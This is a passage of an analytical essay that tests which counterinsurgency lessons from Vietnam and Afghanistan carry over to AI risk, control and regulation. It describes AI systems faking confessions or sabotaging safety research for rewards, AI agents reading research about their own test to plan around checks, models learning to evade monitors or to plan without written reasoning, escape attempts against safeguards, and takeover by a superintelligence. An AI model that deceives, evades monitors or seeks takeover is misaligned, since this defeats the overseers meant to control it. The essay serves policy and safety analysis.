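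Developers would also have to check what an AI gave them in return for a reward. It could invent a confession, or do safety research that contained deliberate mistakes. Deals are easier to judge when people can verify the result, for example when an AI reveals a hidden flaw in a program or produces messages that show other agents planning an attack. An early deal could still be useful, since even a few honest answers could give people a warning they would otherwise have missed. But it would be a mistake to rely on deals made now to restrain a much stronger AI later.

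### The people competing over AI

Whether or not future AI systems have political aims, the companies and governments that build them already do. Theorists developed the bargaining model to explain wars between states, and it fits a race between states to build superintelligence rather well. Each government may misjudge the other's progress. If one expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful within a year or two, it may consider attacking the rival's data centres while it still can. A promise from the leading state not to abuse its advantage would be no easier to enforce than the same promise from an AI system.

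States also have cities, civilians and borders in common, as well as long experience of negotiating with each other, while people and AI systems might not. Plan A proposes that the United States and China put their data centres within each other's reach to create the same kind of balance for AI, although Forethought doubts that either side would carry out its threat.

Companies can respond to political methods too. A laboratory that wants to slow down but fears losing its customers to a rival has a grievance that a rule for the whole industry could address. Governments that impose such rules need public consent, possibly for years. Opponents of a pause might be able to wait until voters tire of its drawbacks, without having to win the argument about its purpose, much as insurgents wait for a foreign power to tire of a war.

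Although the attacker in RAND's exercise turned out to be an AI, the players worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter them. They also wanted to set up a private channel to China about rogue AI in advance. Without one, the United States might blame China, the country whose help it most needed, for an attack by an AI that nobody controlled, and prepare for war.

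## Which counterinsurgency lessons still apply

A private channel between Washington and Beijing would help in a crisis no matter who caused it, but only if the two governments had set it up beforehand. The advice to set one up holds even for people who may get only one chance and whose opponent may have no political aims. Other counterinsurgency advice is harder to apply to AI risk. Going through actual lessons can test both premise 3, that some of them work only for someone who can repeat the attempt, and the conclusion that a lesson transfers unchanged only if it needs neither repeated attempts nor a political opponent.

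### Two questions to ask of a lesson

We can test whether a lesson depends on having a second chance by asking if the advice would still be worth following if the first serious failure ended the campaign for good. We can test whether it depends on having a political opponent by asking if the advice would still be worth following against something that adapts to countermeasures but makes no demands and has no supporters.

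Most of the lessons below come from RAND's research and from Clemis's article on Vietnam. The rest come from two recent articles on Afghanistan. Small Wars Journal's *Afghanistan, A History Already Forgotten* (2025) judges the war largely by Galula's principles. Schroden (2026), in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?*, draws on 13 years of analysing the war as it happened.

| Lesson | Source | Needs a second attempt? | Needs a political opponent? | Result for AI risk |
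|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define success before starting | Clemis | No | No | Survives |
| Match means to ends | Clemis | No | No | Survives |
| Coordinate the agencies involved | RAND | No | No | Survives |
| Expect the other side to adapt | Clemis | No | No | Survives |
| Measure results, not activity | Schroden | No | No | Survives |
| Don't let success depend on a weak partner | RAND | No | No | Survives, for example where AI systems oversee other AI systems |
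| Learn and adapt | RAND | Usually | No | Changes: learn from rehearsals and survivable failures |
| Be patient | RAND | Often | No | Changes: helps only while the yearly risk is falling |
| Cut off outside support | RAND | No | No | Changes: limit access to computing power |
| Rely on recovering from a poor start | RAND | Yes | No | Fails |
| Wait for the enemy's will to break | Clemis | Yes | Usually | Fails |
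| Offer amnesty | RAND | No | Yes | Fails against a superintelligence |
| Win popular support | Small Wars Journal | No | Yes | Divided: fails against the AI, holds for regulation |

Premise 3 holds for at least two of these lessons. The lesson about cutting off outside support passes on both questions but still has to change. This is consistent with the conclusion, which sets only a necessary condition.

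### Aims, means and coordination

Clemis quotes Clausewitz's advice that nobody should start a war without knowing what he wants to achieve and how he means to fight. In Clemis's view, American leaders knew what they wanted in Vietnam but had muddled ideas about how to get it. In Afghanistan they were unclear about the aim itself. According to Small Wars Journal, they never settled whether they were hunting al-Qaeda or defeating an insurgency. It quotes Joe Biden, then vice president, as saying after the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 that "the Taliban per se is not our enemy", although American troops had been fighting the Taliban for about ten years.

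A country that can fight again may discover partway through a war what it should have been aiming for, but people with only one attempt have to decide on their aim earlier. If an AI company doesn't decide in advance what evidence would justify running a very capable system, it will have to decide once the system is ready, with competitors close behind and investors waiting.

Methods have to suit the opponent as well as the goal. Schroden describes American forces using the same cycle of intelligence, raids and drone strikes against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. It did serious damage to al-Qaeda, which was small, hierarchical and mostly foreign. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times as numerous, deliberately decentralised and entirely Afghan, and they kept growing. AI developers could make a similar mistake by relying on a method that works on today's models. Reading written reasoning is a good way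 to catch an agent that writes down its plans, but it gives little protection against one that can plan without writing anything.

The advice to expect adaptation also applies after a victory. Clemis recalls that just after the Gulf War of 1991, the American officer Daniel Bolger warned that such a one-sided victory would encourage future enemies to fight as North Vietnam had. Chinese and Russian strategists studied the war closely, although neither country had fought in it. AI agents can also learn from what others publish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read the research paper describing their test and planned around the checks they expected.

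RAND's survey of its own research found a consensus that political and military efforts need a common direction, so that one doesn't undo the other's progress. North Vietnam had this because a single authority ran its fighting, propaganda and diplomacy. Efforts with a common direction can still use more than one method. In the 2010 study, the winning governments used so many good practices at once that RAND could not say which mattered most, and it advised planners to pursue several that supported each other.

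That advice is even better for someone who has only one chance. Suppose three safeguards would each miss 20% of an AI system's escape attempts. If they fail independently, all three would miss only 0.8% of attempts. If they have the same blind spot, all three could miss 20%. Agencies should therefore coordinate their goals and share information, but avoid relying on the same safeguard.

Coordination is also harder when responding to an AI threat than in a war, because nobody commands all the organisations involved. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that officials in RAND's exercise expected to depend heavily on private companies. Most people who understand advanced AI work for such companies. The owners of the affected networks would have the information the government needed, and shutting down dangerous robots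 would require help from manufacturers, some of them abroad.

### Patience while the risk is falling

The governments in RAND's studies that recovered from a bad start often took years to do so. Waiting carries a different risk when each year brings some chance of decisive failure. The constant 1% yearly chance used earlier gives a total of about 63% over a century. If the yearly chance stays at 1% for ten years while people work to reduce it, then drops to 0.1%, the century's total is about 17%. If it instead rises to 2% after those ten years, the total is about 85%.

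Patience is good advice only while the yearly risk is falling, and anyone who recommends it should be able to explain what is lowering the risk. A pause in AI development might lower it immediately, but hidden projects and cheaper chips could later raise it again.

### From supply lines to computing power

Cutting off insurgents' support has some of the strongest evidence behind it. Insurgents need recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places to hide. In RAND's 2010 study, all eight winning governments disrupted at least three sources of such support, and none of the 22 losers disrupted more than two. Disrupting support is easier for a government that is already winning, so the figures probably overstate how much the disruption contributed to victory.

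Sealing borders against insurgents is not enough by itself to win. In Algeria the French built the Morice Line, which according to RAND sealed the borders with Tunisia and Morocco, but France still gave up the war.

Whatever its aims, an AI system also has needs, most obviously computing power. Schroden notes that the American targeting cycle grew out of theories about destroying physical systems such as electrical grids, and he blames its failure against the Taliban partly on the assumption that people behave as predictably as those systems. An AI that depends on a few data centres is closer to a grid in this respect. Attacking its supplies might work better than it did against the Taliban, at least until the system has copied itself to more places than people can find.

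The suppliers would be different, though. The Taliban's leaders planned, recruited and trained in Pakistan, while a dangerous AI would probably start out on its developer's own chips. Limiting its access to computing power would mean restricting a legitimate industry, preferably before anyone knew which system was dangerous. MIRI's proposed agreement and Plan A both do this by tracking chips. The limits would have to get stricter if developers learned to do more with less computing power.

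Afghanistan shows two ways such an effort can go wrong. Small Wars Journal reports that the Taliban made up to $400 million from extortion, drug trafficking and other crimes in 2011 and 2012, but that American officials treated opium as Europe's drug problem and made no full-scale effort to destroy it. Officials who see chips only as a trade issue could overlook a danger in the same way. The United States also gave Pakistan aid for decades while Pakistan supported the Taliban. Governments that agree to limit computing power will need a way to check what their partners are doing.

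### "Learn and adapt" in three settings

All eight winning governments in RAND's 2010 study adapted when the insurgents changed their methods, but so did six of the 22 losers. Adapting seems to have helped but not to have been enough on its own. How far the advice to adapt applies to AI depends on how well people could recover from a failure.

A company fixing a current model can follow the advice almost unchanged, because it can find a fault, correct it and test the model again. The main danger is that it will learn the wrong thing efficiently. In Schroden's account, General Stanley McChrystal's counterterrorism force went from several raids a week to ten or more a night, and used what it found in each raid to plan others. Over the whole war, American forces killed thousands of Taliban commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters. They kept getting better at raids without finding out whether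 the raids were helping them win. An AI company could likewise close loopholes faster every month while its training kept rewarding models for finding new ones.

Early success can also be misleading. RAND found that in 14 of the 22 wars that governments lost, they had earlier gained the upper hand through escalating repression and collective punishment. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving could also bring only a temporary improvement, if the model learns to avoid the monitor.

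A fix that works on a small scale may also fail when a company applies it everywhere. In 2010 American special forces began setting up local police in selected Afghan villages. According to Small Wars Journal, the programme worked at first, but its organisers then expanded it too quickly. Some recruits were secretly Taliban, and others existed only on paper so that commanders could keep their pay.

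If humans lose influence to AI slowly, they may have years to learn but could lose the ability to act on what they know. Good information doesn't solve this problem. Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting inspector general, said many people had known the war in Afghanistan wasn't working (Defense One, 2025). His office had recorded the growing number of districts that fell to the Taliban, and he said "you could predict the future based on what we were saying".

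People would therefore need to decide in advance which signs should trigger a response, and choose responses they could still carry out. For example, a tax office could try once a year to run for a week without its AI systems. If the office failed, it would survive the failure, and the government could retrain staff before the office became completely dependent on AI. The exercise would be useful only if the government had agreed beforehand to act on the result.

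Countries could also learn from each other's mistakes if they adopted AI at different speeds, though Afghanistan gives some reason to doubt that they would. South Vietnam's government lasted two years after American troops left, and the Soviet-backed government in Kabul lasted three years after the Soviet army left. Afghan leaders had both examples to study, but their own government fell before the American evacuation was over.

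If an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage tried to take over, nobody could use the lesson afterwards, so the lessons have to come earlier, from weaker systems, near misses and rehearsals. Smith and colleagues designed their exercises assuming that the US government is more likely to develop its AI policy through crises than to make most of it in advance. Making policy this way could work for crises that the country survives, but not for a decisive AI failure.

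The exercises are partly a way to learn some of the lessons without going through the crisis. Their players learned in two hours that the United States had no plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines, and many feared that responding effectively to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread that far. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND has since run with 119 participants on a different scenario, in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic.

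Officials learn about their own side from these rehearsals, such as which systems they can shut down and what information they lack. They learn much less about how a superintelligence would behave, because the rehearsals' designers have to invent its behaviour. A plan for responding after a takeover begins would also be of little use if the AI's advantage were decisive. Adapting here therefore has to include the option of not running the system at all. A developer that would go ahead whatever the tests showed would gain very little from them.

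The same lesson thus relies on a second attempt in one setting but must work without one in another. The argument's conclusion should be narrowed slightly, because it treats AI risk as a single thing and so would rule out ordinary trial and error even for faults that a company can safely correct. It is more accurate to ask whether a lesson applies to a particular kind of failure. But people may not know which kind they are facing, since a system could gain a decisive advantage without anyone noticing. When in serious doubt, it is safer to assume there will be no second attempt.

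### Recovery, willpower and amnesty

Preparing to recover from failure is still useful for AI risk. In *War by Other Means* (2008), RAND advised the United States to build forces that could carry out its plans and also "recover from plans gone awry". AI planners can likewise prepare backup communications and shutdown switches for failures that people might survive. But they should reject any plan that is acceptable only if recovery works, because the first serious failure could be final.

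Clemis calls both Vietnam and Afghanistan tests of will rather than strength, and the United States lost both. Winning such a test requires the ability to absorb repeated losses and an opponent that will eventually find its own losses too painful, neither of which can be counted on with AI. AI agents may never get tired or discouraged, and deleting one copy of a model doesn't demoralise the rest. Time may even favour the AI if developers keep making it more capable.

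In RAND's 2010 study, five of the eight winning governments offered amnesty or rewards, and none of the 22 losers did. RAND declined to draw a conclusion because its definition of amnesty might have confused cause and effect, since a government that is winning can more easily persuade insurgents to turn themselves in. Small Wars Journal goes further and argues that reconciliation works only when an insurgent is so badly beaten that he sees no other choice.

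If that is right, amnesty works only on a weaker opponent, so it might have some use with early AI systems but not with a superintelligence.

### Popular support

Small Wars Journal shares Galula's view that the population is the key to victory. RAND concludes more narrowly that the population is central only when it is the insurgents' main source of supplies. In Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan, most people in the conflict area supported the government, but the insurgents got their supplies mainly from abroad, and the governments lost. Turkey and Croatia lacked majority support in the conflict area but cut the insurgents' supplies and won.

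By that standard, popular support would matter against an AI only while it still needed people's help.

Regulation needs public support whether or not the AI does, and Clemis warns that this support tends to erode in long conflicts with unclear aims. In Afghanistan, according to Small Wars Journal, Americans built schools in villages where children were too afraid of the Taliban to attend. They also tied some of their assistance to rapid social change that alienated many rural people. Governments could similarly lose support for AI regulation if they asked people to give up useful products without explaining what danger the limits were meant to reduce, or if the limits failed to reduce it.

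The two audiences may also overlap. An AI system that wanted fewer restrictions, or a company that profited from it, might try to persuade voters to lift them, as Hanoi tried to turn Americans against the war. The public would then be worth winning over even if the AI would not need people's loyalty once it was free.

### Whether this is just good management

Most of the lessons that still apply are standard advice for running a large organisation, such as defining goals, choosing suitable means and talking to other departments. A critic could therefore fairly ask what counterinsurgency adds.

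The criticism is largely right about the content of the lessons. This is almost inevitable, because the two questions exclude advice that depends on repeated campaigns or political enemies, which is much of what makes counterinsurgency distinctive. Even within the field, RAND complained in 2010 that advice usually rested on common sense, a general sense of history or one or two cases.

The campaigns are more useful for showing how capable institutions fail to follow advice they already have. RAND's 2006 survey describes the continued American failures as puzzling because hundreds or even thousands of publications had already studied earlier counterinsurgencies. It cites the terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman, who compared the American experience to *Groundhog Day*, a film in which the hero has to relive the same day until he gets it right.

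According to Schroden, the military favored raids partly because the number of people killed or captured was easy to count, raids seemed an obvious way to weaken an enemy, and those who carried them out or argued for them kept getting promoted. Success at raids therefore gave more influence to the people least likely to question them. An AI company could develop a similar problem if it counted the flaws it fixed and mainly promoted people who released products quickly, even if everyone there agreed that safety came first.

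The Foreign Service Journal (2024) reports that when Congress and SIGAR criticised American agencies over Afghanistan, the agencies tended to look for ways to avoid "the appearance of failure" instead of collecting the evidence they needed to improve. It recommends holding agencies accountable first for failing to learn. An AI regulator could apply this by treating a company that reports and investigates an incident more leniently than one that hides it. Companies would then have less reason to conceal warning shots.

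Industrial accidents and financial crises could offer many of the same lessons, so counterinsurgency has no special authority here. Its value as evidence also depends on whether better decisions would have changed the results. If Mack is right that uneven stakes largely decide such wars, good management might not have saved the American effort. Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the defeat looks more like the result of bad decisions than something inevitable. The official inquiry, the Afghanistan War Commission, has not yet given its answer and plans to deliver its final report in the summer of 2027, according to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026).

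The advice could have helped even if the war was unwinnable. Leaders who asked why their plan should work, and found no good answer, could have chosen a smaller aim or left years earlier. Asking that question first is even more important for people deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because they may be unable to back out once they have started.
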